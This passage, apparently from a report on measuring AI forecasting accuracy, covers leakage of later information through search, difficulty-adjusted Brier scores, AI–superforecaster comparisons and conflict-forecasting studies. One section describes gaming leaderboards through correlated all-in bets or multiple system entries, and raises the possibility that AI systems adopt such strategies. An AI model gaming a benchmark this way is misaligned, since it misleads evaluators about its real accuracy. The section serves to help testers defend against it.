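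The researchers measured the effect on scores using 93 yes/no questions from 2025 for which Google had returned the answer. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b scored 0.242 when given only clean pages, hardly better than forecasting 50% every time. With the pages that leaked most, it scored 0.108. The average effect in an ordinary test would be smaller, because the researchers chose these questions for their leaks and because an agent that reads ten pages may miss the one with the answer. Recent questions are safer, since pages have had less time to change. Later information appeared in 46% of the pages Google returned for questions from 2021 and 27% for those from 2025.

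Even after pages with later information are removed, the ranking of search results can hint at what turned out to matter, because it reflects what people now consider important. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with a date limit of December 2018 and found the city's Institute of Virology high in the results, although it became widely known only with the covid pandemic. A search that only matches words would avoid this problem but would find worse evidence.

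### Adding a second filter

Ma and colleagues tried to make live search safe by checking the content of each result as well as its date. They used 300 questions that resolved between March and September 2026, and admitted a question for a given model only if

model's cutoff ≤ forecast date < resolution date.

The forecast date was always the day before resolution. A separate language model read each search result, without seeing the question or the answer, and removed anything that contained information from after the forecast date.

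Four models answered the questions under three conditions. On a scale where 100 is perfect, they scored 41 to 45 without search, 56 to 61 with search and both filters, and 72 to 73 with search and only the date filter. Removing the content filter raised scores by 13 to 16 points, more than the 11-point gap between the best and worst of the 27 model configurations in the main test. Readers therefore cannot rank models from different studies unless the studies filtered search results in the same way.

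Not all of those points came from leaks. The content filter kept only about 40% of the results, and it removed some legitimate material, such as published schedules of future events. It also missed some leaks. An audit of 10,000 results that had passed both filters found later facts in 137 of them (1.37%). If leaks were spread evenly, an agent that read eight such results per forecast would see at least one leak in about one forecast in ten.

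*Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) describes a similar filter, which also blocks content that reveals the answer. Ma and colleagues object that a filter with access to the correct answer may remove legitimate evidence that points to it, which would make forecasting harder than it was at the time.

### Frozen archives and replayed markets

A frozen archive replaces live search with a large collection of pages saved before the outcomes exist. This keeps out later pages and gives every model the same evidence. FutureSearch's Bench to the Future 3 uses this method for its 1,907 resolved questions. But an agent cannot follow a lead to a page that nobody saved, and the archive's owner has to start collecting before anyone knows which pages will be useful. The order of search results can also still leak information about outcomes. El Lahib and colleagues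 note that the first version of Bench to the Future used Google's current ranking to order its saved pages.

Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2026), in *Hindcast*, had models forecast Polymarket markets that had already resolved, using an archive of 18.3 million Reddit posts and comments. The archive returns only material from before the forecast date. The market's price on that date provides a human forecast for comparison. Access to the archive improved the Brier scores of eight out of nine open models, the best of them from 0.234 to 0.179. It made forecasts worse on entertainment questions, where agents took fans' excitement about a song as evidence that it would top the charts.

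The choice of markets probably makes the search tool look better than it is. Ye and colleagues kept a market only if an automatic check that knew the outcome had found strong evidence in the archive. For a typical market, early posts are more likely to be missing or misleading. Geopolitics was also one of the smallest topics among the 216 markets, so the results provide little evidence about strategic questions.

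Neither archive protects against what a model learned in training. The models in the Hindcast test were all older than the events, but a newer model's training data could include the outcomes.

### Training up to a fixed date, and why question sets expire

Training a model only on earlier text is the only way to be sure that its memory contains no later outcomes. Researchers have built families of such models, including ChronoGPT, which has a version for the end of every year from 1999 to 2024. But these models are very small, with about 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and their scores can't be used to judge a leading model's forecasting ability. They are more useful as a baseline, as in Arunkumar and colleagues' test.

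A pastcasting set can therefore test leading models only for a limited time. Bosse and colleagues' questions had all resolved by the end of 2025. Zhang and Stadie give the cutoff of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 as January 2026, so that model may have seen any of the answers in training, and the set can no longer test its forecasting. Freezing the search results does not solve this problem. A comparison of several models has to use questions from after the models' latest cutoff, so adding one new model can make most of a set unusable. Paleka and colleagues add that pastcasting may become impossible if developers start updating their models continuously.

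### What to check before trusting a score

Xu and colleagues recommend that every study list the leaks it has not closed. Where a study does not, a reader can work through these points:

1. Compare the date of each forecast with the date when the outcome became public, which can be earlier than the official resolution. One of Ma and colleagues' questions, about a race in Monaco, leaked because a report of the race appeared on the last day that the search allowed.
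2. In pastcasting, check that every question opened after the model's release, or at least several months after its stated cutoff.
3. Disregard scores on older questions if the only protection was an instruction to ignore later knowledge.
4. Check that someone wrote the questions before the events, and that every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test.
5. Find out what the model could search. A date filter alone is not enough. A content filter needs an audit in which people check a sample of the results it let through.
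6. When comparing models, make sure that they answered the same questions under the same search restrictions.

Developers of forecasting tests often call them "contamination-resistant". For a live test, the term can guarantee that the model did not know the outcome, provided that the event was still undecided when the model answered. For pastcasting, it means only that the tester has made leaks less likely, and the protection is only as good as the weakest barrier around the training data, the questions and the search results. The term does not guarantee in either case that the model worked out the forecast itself, since the model may have copied a market price or repeated a base rate.

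## Scoring the forecasts and comparing them with people and markets

A Brier score depends on how hard the questions were, so testers compare it with the scores of people or markets. If everyone answered the same questions, testers can subtract one average score from the other. They can't do this for ForecastBench's most important comparison, between the latest models and superforecasters. The superforecasters made their forecasts on a single day in July 2024, and Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds note in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* that the latest models have answered none of the same questions.

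### ForecastBench's difficulty adjustment

The Forecasting Research Institute estimates how difficult each question was and subtracts that estimate from the forecaster's Brier score. For a question from a forecasting platform, Bastani and colleagues use the market's Brier score as the estimate, so a negative adjusted score means that the forecaster beat the market. Suppose system A averages 0.10 on questions where the market averaged 0.08, and system B averages 0.15 on harder questions where the market averaged 0.17. A has the better raw score, but B ranks higher because its adjusted score is −0.02 and A's is +0.02.

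Questions from data series have no market price, so the institute uses a two-way fixed effects model for them, which treats each score as the sum of one number for the forecaster and another for the question. Scores from different rounds can be compared because some systems answered questions in several rounds. If the same system scored 0.20 on the 2024 questions and 0.15 on the 2026 questions, the newer ones were apparently 0.05 easier. A new system that scored 0.12 in 2026 would then have scored about 0.17 in 2024, which is worse than the 0.14 that a person scored that year.

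This assumes that the linking model forecast equally well in both years. If its knowledge were outdated in the second year, the new questions would look harder than they were, which would make the newer systems seem better than they are. According to Dominus, the institute therefore stops using a model to estimate difficulty more than a year after that model's training cutoff. In the institute's simulations, rankings by adjusted score correlated at 0.91 with the forecasters' true order, compared with 0.64 for rankings by plain Brier score.

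The published rankings use one more conversion. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds introduced the Brier Index in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*:

Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100.

Always forecasting 50% earns 50 points on the index, and perfect foresight earns 100. Dominus works through the superforecasters' result on the 57 market questions that had resolved by August 2026. Their median forecast scored 0.0830 and the market scored 0.1003, so their adjusted score was the difference, −0.0173. Adding back the average difficulty of all the market questions, 0.0769, gives 0.0596, which converts to 75.6 on the index.

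That average changes as more questions resolve, so the index can move when no forecast has changed. The superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although they had made no new forecasts. Index values are therefore comparable only if they come from the same date. The index is also not a proper scoring rule, as the Forecasting Research Institute acknowledged when a reader pointed it out. The institute says this does not affect its ranking.

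### Metaculus's head-to-head score

In Metaculus's FutureEval, AI systems ("bots") and professional forecasters answer the same questions, so the comparison needs no estimate of difficulty. On a yes/no question, the bots' head-to-head score is

100 × ln(p_bots / p_pros),

where each p is the probability that the team gave to what actually happened. Zero is a tie, and a negative score means that the professionals did better. Suppose the bots say 60% and the professionals 70%. If the event happens, the bots score 100 × ln(60/70) = −15.4. If it doesn't, they score 100 × ln(40/30) = +28.8. If 70% was the right probability, the bots lose about 2.2 points on average, even though they win three times in ten.

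Wilson's report on the spring 2026 season, *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (2026), explains how Metaculus chose the teams. The bot team consisted of the ten bots with the highest total scores on a separate set of questions, so any luck that helped a bot get selected did not carry over to the comparison. Each team's forecast on a yes/no question was the median of its members' forecasts. The professionals had three days for each question and could read each other's forecasts and comments. The bots had only the last hour and a half and could not see the professionals' forecasts.

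### How many questions a comparison needs

The number of questions needed depends on the size of the difference and on how much the gap between two forecasters' scores varies from one question to the next. If σ is the standard deviation of that gap and d is the true average difference, a tester who wants an 80% chance of a statistically significant result (at the usual 5% level) needs about

n = (2.8σ / d)²

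questions. Dominus gives a 95% interval of −0.0354 to −0.0016 for the superforecasters' adjusted score on 57 questions, which implies that σ is about 0.065. With that value, the formula gives:

| True difference in Brier score | Questions needed if both answer the same ones | Questions needed per forecaster if they answer different ones |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 37 | 74 |
| 0.017 | 115 | 230 |
| 0.01 | 330 | 660 |
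| 0.005 | 1,325 | 2,650 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many questions. The last column assumes that the tester has adjusted for difficulty. Without that adjustment, detecting a difference of 0.01 would take about 3,400 questions per forecaster, because market questions vary so much in difficulty. All these figures assume that the questions are independent.

With 57 questions, a tester can reliably detect only differences of about 0.024 or more. So a system that is 0.015 worse than the superforecasters on market questions would still have a good chance of appearing equal to them.

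### ForecastBench results

In late 2024, the superforecasters were well ahead. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released that October, had an adjusted Brier score of 0.117, about 0.032 worse than theirs. A year later, an early version of xAI's Grok 4.20 had narrowed the gap to 0.017. In January 2026, Bastani and colleagues extrapolated the trend and expected parity in November 2026, with a 95% interval from January 2026 to November 2027.

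In July, the Forecasting Research Institute announced likely parity between AI systems and superforecasters. It tested whether each leading system was less accurate than the superforecasters and reported p-values. Here, a p-value is the chance of seeing a shortfall at least as large as the observed one if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate. The p-value was 0.41 for the top system, from Cassi AI, 0.15 and 0.16 for two systems from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. All are well above the usual threshold of 0.05. But a high p-value does not prove equality, and the institute describes the results as more consistent with parity than with AI being ahead.

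AI systems had caught up on data-series questions in May. In July, Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which the institute considers the better test of human-like forecasting. That lead was small. In Dominus's figures for August, Cassi's system beat the market by 0.022 (95% interval 0.006 to 0.040) and the superforecasters beat the market by 0.017 (0.002 to 0.035), so the two intervals mostly overlap.

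In October, Harford reported overall scores of 68.9 for the superforecasters, 68.8 for the best specialised AI systems, 62.8 for ordinary people and just over 61 for standard language models. The top two are effectively tied, since the difference between them is about 0.0006 on the Brier scale and confirming it would take more than 80,000 questions. Neither is close to perfect. Harford points out that someone could score 68.9 by assigning a 68.9% probability to every outcome that later occurred.

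### FutureEval and the Metaculus Cup

FutureEval's results are more recent and come from people and bots answering the same questions. Wilson (2026) published the latest on 1 December in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*.

| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
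| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 (implied by the p-value) |

In spring 2025, when the professionals gave a 70% probability to the outcome that occurred, the bot team typically gave it about 57%. By summer 2026, the two teams' probabilities were almost equally good. The summer difference of 0.26 points was not statistically significant (p = 0.935), and neither was the change since spring (p = 0.784). The measured gap shrank, but the summer interval is wider than the spring one, so a large lead for either team is harder to rule out than before.

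In spring, the professionals did better on 64% of the 99 questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. Nine of the ten professionals finished above every individual bot that season, and four of the ten did so in summer. The near-tie applies only to the best bots combined. When Metaculus combined all 274 summer bots, they scored −12.08.

In the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest, people and bots compete on one leaderboard. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that AI systems held five of the top ten places in the summer Cup on 20 August. A bot called laertes led with 661 points, ahead of a human forecaster with 621. An AI went on to win the Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). Even De Neufville, who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, thinks such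 results are closer to exhibition matches than to strict head-to-head tests. Another AI win would strengthen the evidence, but the next Cup, which opened in August, runs until 1 January 2027 (Metaculus, 2026).

*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) concludes that AI forecasters now "equal or beat" the best people on traditional forecasting questions, and that general-purpose models are only about six months behind the specialised systems. There is good evidence that AI forecasters equal the best people, but the evidence that they beat them is limited to one Cup and a lead on ForecastBench's market questions that could be due to chance.

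### Is the human baseline out of date?

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, published in response to the July announcement, disputes the ForecastBench comparison. It argues that the institute compared AI systems that keep improving with human forecasts from 2024. The superforecasters also worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. They normally discuss questions in teams, which did better than individuals in the Good Judgment Project, and revise their answers as news arrives.

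The institute accepts part of this. It says its extrapolation from 2024 becomes less reliable over time, and it has announced a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026. Until it publishes those results, the comparison still uses the human forecasts from 2024.

There is reason to think that the old baseline has not distorted the result much. The adjustment is imperfect because most forecasters do better relative to the market on questions where the market is unsure, so a set with many such questions improves their adjusted scores. Dominus therefore checked whether the superforecasters had received an unusually easy or hard mix of market questions. Correcting for the mix changed their score only from −0.0173 to −0.0179.

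The other reason is that FutureEval's professionals, who make new forecasts every season and can discuss them, are now also level with the best bots. In July, Good Judgment could still point out that Metaculus's professionals had led by a large margin in every contest, but that is no longer true after the spring and summer 2026 results.

Neither comparison tests Good Judgment's point that professionals who follow a question for months may be better than bots at revising a forecast when a government changes course. This skill matters for strategic judgment because anyone dealing with an opponent has to keep revising what they expect. Good Judgment proposes a new contest that would test it directly, with continual updates, several time horizons and questions from real decision-makers.

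### Copying the market price

ForecastBench gives forecasters the market price for each market question from ten days before the forecasts are due. Dominus calculated what a system would score by repeating that price and called the result the copier line. In August 2026 it was 70.9 on the index for market questions. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 scored at or below it, so about three quarters would have done at least as well by submitting the price unchanged.

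Dominus also tested 527 forecasters individually and puts first the finding that 442 did significantly worse than the market. This is less damning than it sounds, because the test used the market price on the day the forecasts were due. That price reflected ten more days of news than the one in the question set and was more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.077 compared with 0.084. The institute considers the later price a fair standard because entrants are allowed to use search tools and can look it up.

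ForecastBench also ran standard models with and without the market price. The typical model scored 68.1 on market questions when given the price and 51.5 without it, and the lower score is barely better than always saying 50%. Almost all of these models' apparent skill on one-off events therefore came from the price. No such comparison exists for the specialised systems at the top of the ranking, but Cassi says that in one of its entries, a language model reviews any forecast that differs a lot from the market's and may adjust it. This step improved the entry's Brier score by nearly 0.01.

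The superforecasters also saw the market prices, and one wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." Using the price is sensible if the aim is an accurate forecast, so Paleka and colleagues suggest giving it to every system and measuring how much each system improves on it. By that standard, Cassi's system and the superforecasters improve on the price, but most other entries do not.

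Good Judgment argues that systems which rely on prices cannot tell when the market is wrong. Its evidence is the Financial Times test on US Federal Reserve decisions, in which the AI system wrote that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers" for one meeting. The company says superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. Its main example is September 2025, when they stayed at 100% for a rate cut while the market was in the low 90s. But a market at 93% would have scored only 0.005 worse than they did on the Brier scale, so this one decision is very weak evidence of who has better judgment.

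To measure how well a system forecasts on its own, evaluators should give it questions that no market covers, or run it twice, with and without access to market prices. Many questions that matter to a negotiator, such as whether a particular faction will accept a draft agreement, have no market price to copy anyway.

### Lucky winners

Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a superforecaster's warning that, "given enough evaluations, eventually one will fall under this mark by chance." In Dominus's analysis, 90 of the 527 forecasters were close enough to the market that they might have been exactly as good as it. If all 90 were, each would still have a 2.5% chance of appearing significantly better, so about two should do so by luck. Two forecasters, Cassi's system and the superforecasters, did appear significantly better. After a correction for the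 number of tests, no forecaster had demonstrably beaten the market.

Dominus replies that these two results deserve more trust than the correction implies, because other people had singled out both forecasters before his analysis. This is a good argument for the superforecasters, whom Good Judgment had selected for their record on earlier questions. It is weaker for Cassi's system, which the institute singled out in July for leading this same ranking. Most of the forecasts behind that lead were probably also in the August data. Metaculus uses a better check for its bot team, choosing the best systems on one set of questions and scoring them on another.

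### Betting everything on one scenario

A developer can also deliberately improve the odds of a lucky win by betting on an event that decides many of the questions. In an extreme version of the earlier election example, A and B are still equally likely to win, but ten questions all resolve yes if A wins and no if B wins. A calibrated forecaster says 50% on every question, a bold one assumes A will win and says 100%, and a third leans only slightly towards A.

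| Forecast on all ten questions | Brier score if A wins | Brier score if B wins | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (calibrated) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 60% (slight lean) | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| 100% (bold) | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |

The bold forecaster's expected score is twice as bad as the calibrated forecaster's, but it still has an even chance of getting the better score. The forecaster who leans slightly toward one outcome has the same chance, and its expected score is only 0.01 worse than the calibrated forecaster's.

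The result can also look far more convincing than it is. If A wins, the bold forecaster has ten perfect answers. A tester who treated the questions as independent would calculate a 1 in 1,024 chance of guessing all ten, but the real chance was 1 in 2. Adding the ten questions to a larger set doesn't help much. If they make up a tenth of a 100-question test, a successful bet improves the overall Brier score by 0.025, more than the 0.017 that separated the best AI system from the superforecasters in January 2026. Adjusting for difficulty makes no difference, because it subtracts the same amount from the score of everyone who answered the question.

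Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who admitted to structuring the answers to maximise the chance of winning rather than the accuracy of each one. They do not know whether AI systems do this, and doubt that current models are consistent enough to keep to such a strategy across many questions. But a developer can do it by entering two versions of a system. If ten questions all depend on whether A or B wins, and one version answers as if A will win while the other answers as if B will, one of them is certain to get all ten right.

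Metaculus reduces the problem by giving less weight to some related questions when it ranks the bots. Testing over several unrelated events is more effective. With ten separate elections and ten questions on each, a forecaster who bet everything on a random candidate in each election would have to guess at least eight of the ten winners to beat the calibrated forecaster's score of 0.25, which has about a 5% chance of happening. The tester should also limit how many versions each developer can enter, or require developers to name their main entry before any questions resolve.

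## Checking whether accuracy comes from understanding the actors

A system can score well on strategic questions without understanding the people involved. Suppose a union has begun a short warning strike and the question is whether a longer one will follow. The forecast might rest on the fact that warning strikes usually lead to longer ones, on a report from that morning that the union has called off its action, or on an inference that the union's leaders are threatening a longer strike mainly to get a better offer. Of these, only insight into the leaders' aims still helps when the usual pattern doesn't hold and no news has come out yet.

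The base-rate comparison described earlier shows whether the system forecasts more accurately than base rates alone would. It is harder to tell whether that accuracy comes from understanding the actors or from reading the news quickly, because the tester has to control what the system reads.

### Bench to the Future 2

In *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (April 2026), Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues at FutureSearch introduce the test set Bench to the Future 2. They kept 1,417 of the questions that Bosse and colleagues had generated about the last weeks of 2025, dropping any with ambiguous rules, doubtful answers or outcomes that people could already have known. For each question, they had saved about 10,100 web pages when it was written. The agents could search and read only this frozen archive of 16.2 million documents. The researchers limited the test to models with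 training cutoffs before October 2025, and found leakage in the newer Claude Opus 4.7.

Four agents ran on the same software but used different models. Their short prompt contained no forecasting advice. A typical forecast took five or six minutes, involved 10 to 20 searches and page reads, and cost at most 50 cents.

| Model | Brier score, own research | Calibration error | Discrimination (higher is better) | Brier score, same research summaries for all |
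|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.131 | 0.005 | 0.073 | 0.153 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.143 | 0.012 | 0.067 | 0.141 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.151 | 0.010 | 0.057 | 0.156 |
| Grok 4.20 Beta | 0.165 | 0.003 | 0.039 | 0.163 |

The calibration and discrimination columns cover forecasts based on the agents' own research, for which Grok completed only 1,300 questions. Based on these figures, a forecaster who always stated the base rate would have scored about 0.199. Opus's error was about a third lower than that baseline, and Grok's was about a sixth lower. Grok had the best calibration but the worst accuracy, much like a forecaster who gives the same chance of rain every day.

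### Separating research from judgment

Opus might have led because it found better evidence or because it drew better conclusions. To find out which, the researchers gave all four models the same research summaries and did not let them search further. Opus's score got worse by 0.022 and Gemini's hardly changed, which put Gemini ahead (see the table's last column). Opus's advantage therefore came from its research.

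The ranking on judgment is less secure because it depends on the prompt. With a longer prompt that included forecasting tips, Gemini's score on the same summaries improved from 0.141 to 0.129. That gain is as large as the gap between Gemini and Opus under the short prompt, so a tester should try several prompts before concluding that one model has better judgment than another.

Giving every model the same evidence also doesn't show whether a model's accuracy comes from understanding the actors. A model can read a summary about a strike, ignore everything in it about the union's leaders and apply the base rate for strikes. Someone has to look at the model's reasoning to find out whether it did this.

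### A better forecaster as a standard

A bad score is weak evidence of bad reasoning, because some well-reasoned forecasts turn out wrong by chance. Liptay and colleagues ran Opus eight times on each of 200 hard questions, and on 89 of them all eight forecasts were on the wrong side of 50%. They could not tell which of these outcomes were real surprises and which a better forecaster would have foreseen.

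They therefore built a reference forecaster that was more accurate than any of the single agents. It scored 0.119 on 1,367 questions, compared with 0.130 for Opus (the 95% interval for the difference is 0.006 to 0.017). Simply averaging four agent runs gave 0.125. They also list other techniques, including giving agents the forecasts for related questions, asking about a longer period first, and correcting biases in the written reasoning. Where the reference forecaster and Opus disagree, reviewers can ask what the better forecaster noticed at the time.

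The researchers also had a language model rank ten habits of good human forecasters by how prominent each was in the agents' explanations. Considering why the forecast might be wrong ranked in the top three in 38% of the reference forecaster's explanations and in fewer than 10% of any other agent's. The difference was smaller for attention to powerful players, which ranked in the top three in 43% of the reference forecaster's explanations and 34% of Opus's. These differences may not explain the reference forecaster's greater accuracy, because a habit can be prominent in an explanation without having improved the forecast. The reference forecaster's explanations also had a different structure, which may have affected the ranking.

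### Strategic errors in 24 of 130 poor forecasts

Expert human forecasters then reviewed 130 of Opus's forecasts. About half had the worst Brier scores, and the rest did worst compared with the reference forecaster. The experts judged most of the 130 to be high quality but found significant strategic errors in 24, counting only errors that Opus repeated in a second run.

Some errors were in forecasting technique. Opus would show that an extreme outcome was unlikely and then also lower its probability for a milder one, or it would keep using a base rate after the process behind it had changed. In most of the errors about actors, Opus misjudged whether leaders would do what they had said or misunderstood what they stood to gain or lose.

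One question was whether Nigeria's university lecturers' union, ASUU, would declare a nationwide strike of at least a week between 15 October and 31 December 2025. The union had begun a two-week warning strike on 13 October, two days too early to count. Opus put the probability at 72% in one run and 75% in the other. It relied on the union's announced plan to escalate and on its president's statement that the next stage "will be total and there will be no going back." But the president had also said that the union would meet after the warning strike to decide what to do. Opus recorded this in its notes but left it out of its final analysis.

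The reference forecaster gave a probability of 30%. Talks had made progress on five of the union's seven demands, and the union usually allowed the government several weeks' grace after suspending a warning strike. A separate four-week ultimatum from Nigeria's main labour federation let the union wait without appearing to back down, and universities would close for Christmas anyway. The union suspended its strike on 22 October and signed an agreement on 23 December that included a 40% pay rise, so the question resolved no.

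The other published case was about whether Brazil's Chamber of Deputies would pass a bill on the circular economy (the reuse and recycling of materials) in the same period. The chamber had repeatedly scheduled the bill in 2025 without voting on it, and industry representatives called the draft a "legislative monster". Opus gave the bill a 30% chance of passing, then 35%. The reference forecaster gave it 70%, because Brazil was about to host COP30, the UN climate summit, and its government would want to present a new environmental law there. The chamber passed the bill on 29 October, 12 days before the summit opened.

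In its first run, Opus made 17 searches about the bill's number and progress and none about the summit. In its second run, it found the summit but still gave most weight to the record of delays, so better research alone would not have fixed the forecast. It had also found a September agreement between the government, the opposition and industry that was meant to settle the complaints Opus was relying on.

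Opus believed the Nigerian union leader too readily, but gave too little weight to the Brazilian finance minister, who had called the bill a government priority. Discounting what leaders say as a general rule would have made the Brazilian forecast worse. The condition Opus dropped and the summit it overlooked are stronger evidence than the two outcomes, because they would be faults whatever had happened. The outcomes do not prove that the reference forecaster's probabilities were right, since events with a 30% chance often happen.

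### Limits of the review

Liptay and colleagues chose the forecasts for this review by their results, which allows hindsight bias even though they present the review as free of it. If the Nigerian union had gone on strike, Opus's 72% would have looked better than the reference forecaster's 30%, and nobody would have examined it for errors. Anyone who knows that a 72% forecast is among the worst can infer that the answer was no.

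The experts reviewed only bad forecasts. Opus may take threats at face value just as often when its forecasts are right, since many leaders do carry them out. Without a review of good forecasts, the 24 cases show that the agent sometimes misreads leaders, but not how much of its total error these misreadings cause. The review also covered only one agent over eleven weeks, and many of the questions were about politics, policy and economics, where mistakes about leaders are most likely to appear.

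### How people forecast decisions in real conflicts

Human experts also find these decisions hard to predict. From the 1980s, J. Scott Armstrong and later Kesten Green gave people descriptions of real conflicts and asked them to choose the most likely decision from a short list. The conflicts were obscure or had changed names, so that participants could not rely on memory or news. Green (2002), in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, compared three methods:

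- In unaided judgment, people read the description and picked a decision.
- Game theorists received the same material by email, with a request to use their expertise. (Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions that depend on what others decide.)
- In role-playing, each student in a group took one part. The group met and negotiated in character until it reached a decision or ran out of time, and that decision was the forecast.

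Green (2005) added three conflicts in *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*. In *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, Green and Armstrong (2004) tested the unaided judgment of specialists in the subject, in conflict management or in forecasting. Together, the two studies give these percentages of correct forecasts:

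| Conflict | Guessing | Students, unaided | Experts, unaided | Game theorists | Role-playing groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists demand state support | 17 | 5 | 10 | 6 | 29 |
| American footballers seek a share of revenue | 25 | 13 | 18 | 29 | 60 |
| Manufacturer wants to sell appliances in supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 38 | 23 | 75 |
| Telephone company attempts a hostile takeover | 25 | 29 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
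| Managers disagree about new steel plants | 33 | 35 | 36 | 22 | 59 |
| Employee disputes her pay grade | 25 | 35 | 31 | 43 | 60 |
| Iraq and Syria near war over river water | 33 | 51 | 50 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses strike over pay | 33 | 64 | 73 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 31 | 32 | 31 | 62 |

Experts did little better than guessing, and those with more than five years' experience were right slightly less often than the others. The most common decision among the role-playing groups was correct in seven of the eight conflicts, compared with three for the game theorists. Green's thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, also reports that people who worked systematically from similar past conflicts were right 45% of the time, so comparing with past cases helped, but less than role-playing did.

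Matching human experts on such questions may therefore prove little about an AI system. However, the percentages cannot be compared with Brier scores, because participants chose one option and mostly gave no probabilities.

### Why acting out the roles worked better than thinking about them

The benefit of role-playing seems to come from the interaction between players, rather than simply from considering each side's point of view. *Role Thinking* tested whether considering viewpoints is enough by asking people to think about how each party in nine conflicts would see the situation before they made a forecast. Naval postgraduate students, who served as the experts, were right 31% of the time and second-year undergraduates 33%, compared with 28% for guessing. Groups that acted out the same conflicts were right 60% of the time.

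Green and Armstrong's explanation is that conflicts are too complex to follow in one's head, because the parties act and react many times and change as they do so. They cite evidence that people treat their best guess about an early step as if it were certain. A forecaster who is 80% sure of each of four successive responses should give the whole sequence only a 41% chance. In a role-play, each person responds to what the others have done, so nobody has to imagine the whole sequence in advance.

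This suggests that telling a model to think about each leader's incentives may not help much. Liptay and colleagues also warn that an agent prompted to pay attention to a factor may not do so. Having separate copies of a model play the parties would be closer to what worked for people, but we can't tell from the human experiments whether it would work for models.

### Criticisms of the conflict experiments

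The experiments were a better test of game theorists' forecasts than of game theory itself. For the 2002 study, Green approached 558 game theorists, and 21 took part. They were unpaid and spent about 40 minutes on each conflict. Green found no evidence that they had built formal models. Students rated how far the game theorists' explanations applied game theory, and the average rating was 2.2 out of 10. Forecasts whose explanations showed more knowledge of the theory were right 48% of the time, compared with 33% for the rest, but the difference could be due to chance.

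According to a blog post, *Game Theory, Game Theorists, University Students, Role-Playing, and Forecasting Ability* (2016), a critic named Bolton also objected that designing a good role-play itself requires game theory. Green (2002) replied in *Embroiled in a conflict* that the commentators' concerns did not threaten his conclusion.

The average for game theorists also depends on which conflicts are included. In the 2002 study, they were right 37% of the time overall. They beat the role-players by 84% to 76% on one case, which concerned a drug company's policy on one of its products. In *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, Armstrong (2002) excluded this case after the results were known because the players were all on the company's board and no opposing party was present. The game theorists' average then fell to 28%, while the role-players' fell only from 64% to 61%.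 His reason is sensible, since role-playing should help most when parties respond to each other. But he was not neutral, because he had supplied much of the data and had told Green that the journal would accept the paper if Green responded reasonably to the reviewers.

Hindsight may also have affected the materials. The researchers compiled most of the lists of possible decisions after the conflicts had ended, and Green drew partly on an article written after the takeover dispute ended. Details that seemed important only once the outcome was known could have steered the role-players towards it. This is less worrying because the other participants read the same material, but someone acting a part may respond more strongly to such hints.

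Eight conflicts is also a small sample, so the result may not hold for other kinds of conflict. Luck is an unlikely explanation, because if neither method were better, role-players would have only a 1 in 256 chance of beating game theorists on all eight. Armstrong called for a replication by someone who expected game theory to do well. Repeating the experiment with language models requires new cases, because the descriptions and outcomes have been public for years and may be in the models' training data.

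### A procedure for testers

1. Score the strategic questions separately, using the coding scheme described earlier, and compare the system with the base rate for each type of event.

2. Withhold evidence in stages. Run each question without any documents, then with a fixed set from several weeks before the deadline, then with later news. Chi and colleagues did something similar with six models. Average accuracy was 58.7% without search, 68.8% with evidence up to the midpoint of the question's period and 74.7% with evidence up to the day before resolution. If a system leads its rivals only at the last stage, it is probably just better at using late news. If it leads weeks earlier with the same documents, and beats the base rate, insight into the actors becomes a more plausible explanation.

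3. Let each system do its own research in a separate run. The change from its score on the fixed documents shows how much its own searches helped or hurt.

4. Have people review the reasoning before they know the outcome, which is easiest in live forecasting. Give them a random sample, plus the questions on which two systems disagree most, whichever turns out to be right. Ask them whether the system identified who would decide, what that person stood to gain or lose, and any conditions attached to a threat or promise. After resolution, compare how often each error occurs in good and bad forecasts. Chi and colleagues instead score reasoning by whether it mentions the events that proved important afterwards. That can penalise a forecaster for sensibly considering a risk that never materialised.

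5. Check that the stated reason affects the forecast, since a model's explanation can leave out what produced its answer. In the Brazilian case, a tester could remove every page that mentions COP30 and run the question again. If the forecast stayed at 70%, the summit was probably not the reason for it.

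## Why an accurate forecast does not settle what to do against an opponent who adapts

A forecaster who understands the people involved still has to turn a probability into a decision. The probability and the stakes are enough to settle that decision when nobody reacts to it, but not when an opponent watches and adjusts. Against such an opponent, a defender can predict every attack correctly and still lose every time.

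### Decisions that nobody reacts to

An orchard owner hears that there may be frost. Heating the trees costs C. If the owner leaves them unheated and frost comes, the lost fruit costs L. Meteorologists call this the cost-loss problem. When the chance of frost is p, going without heating costs pL on average, so the owner should heat the trees whenever

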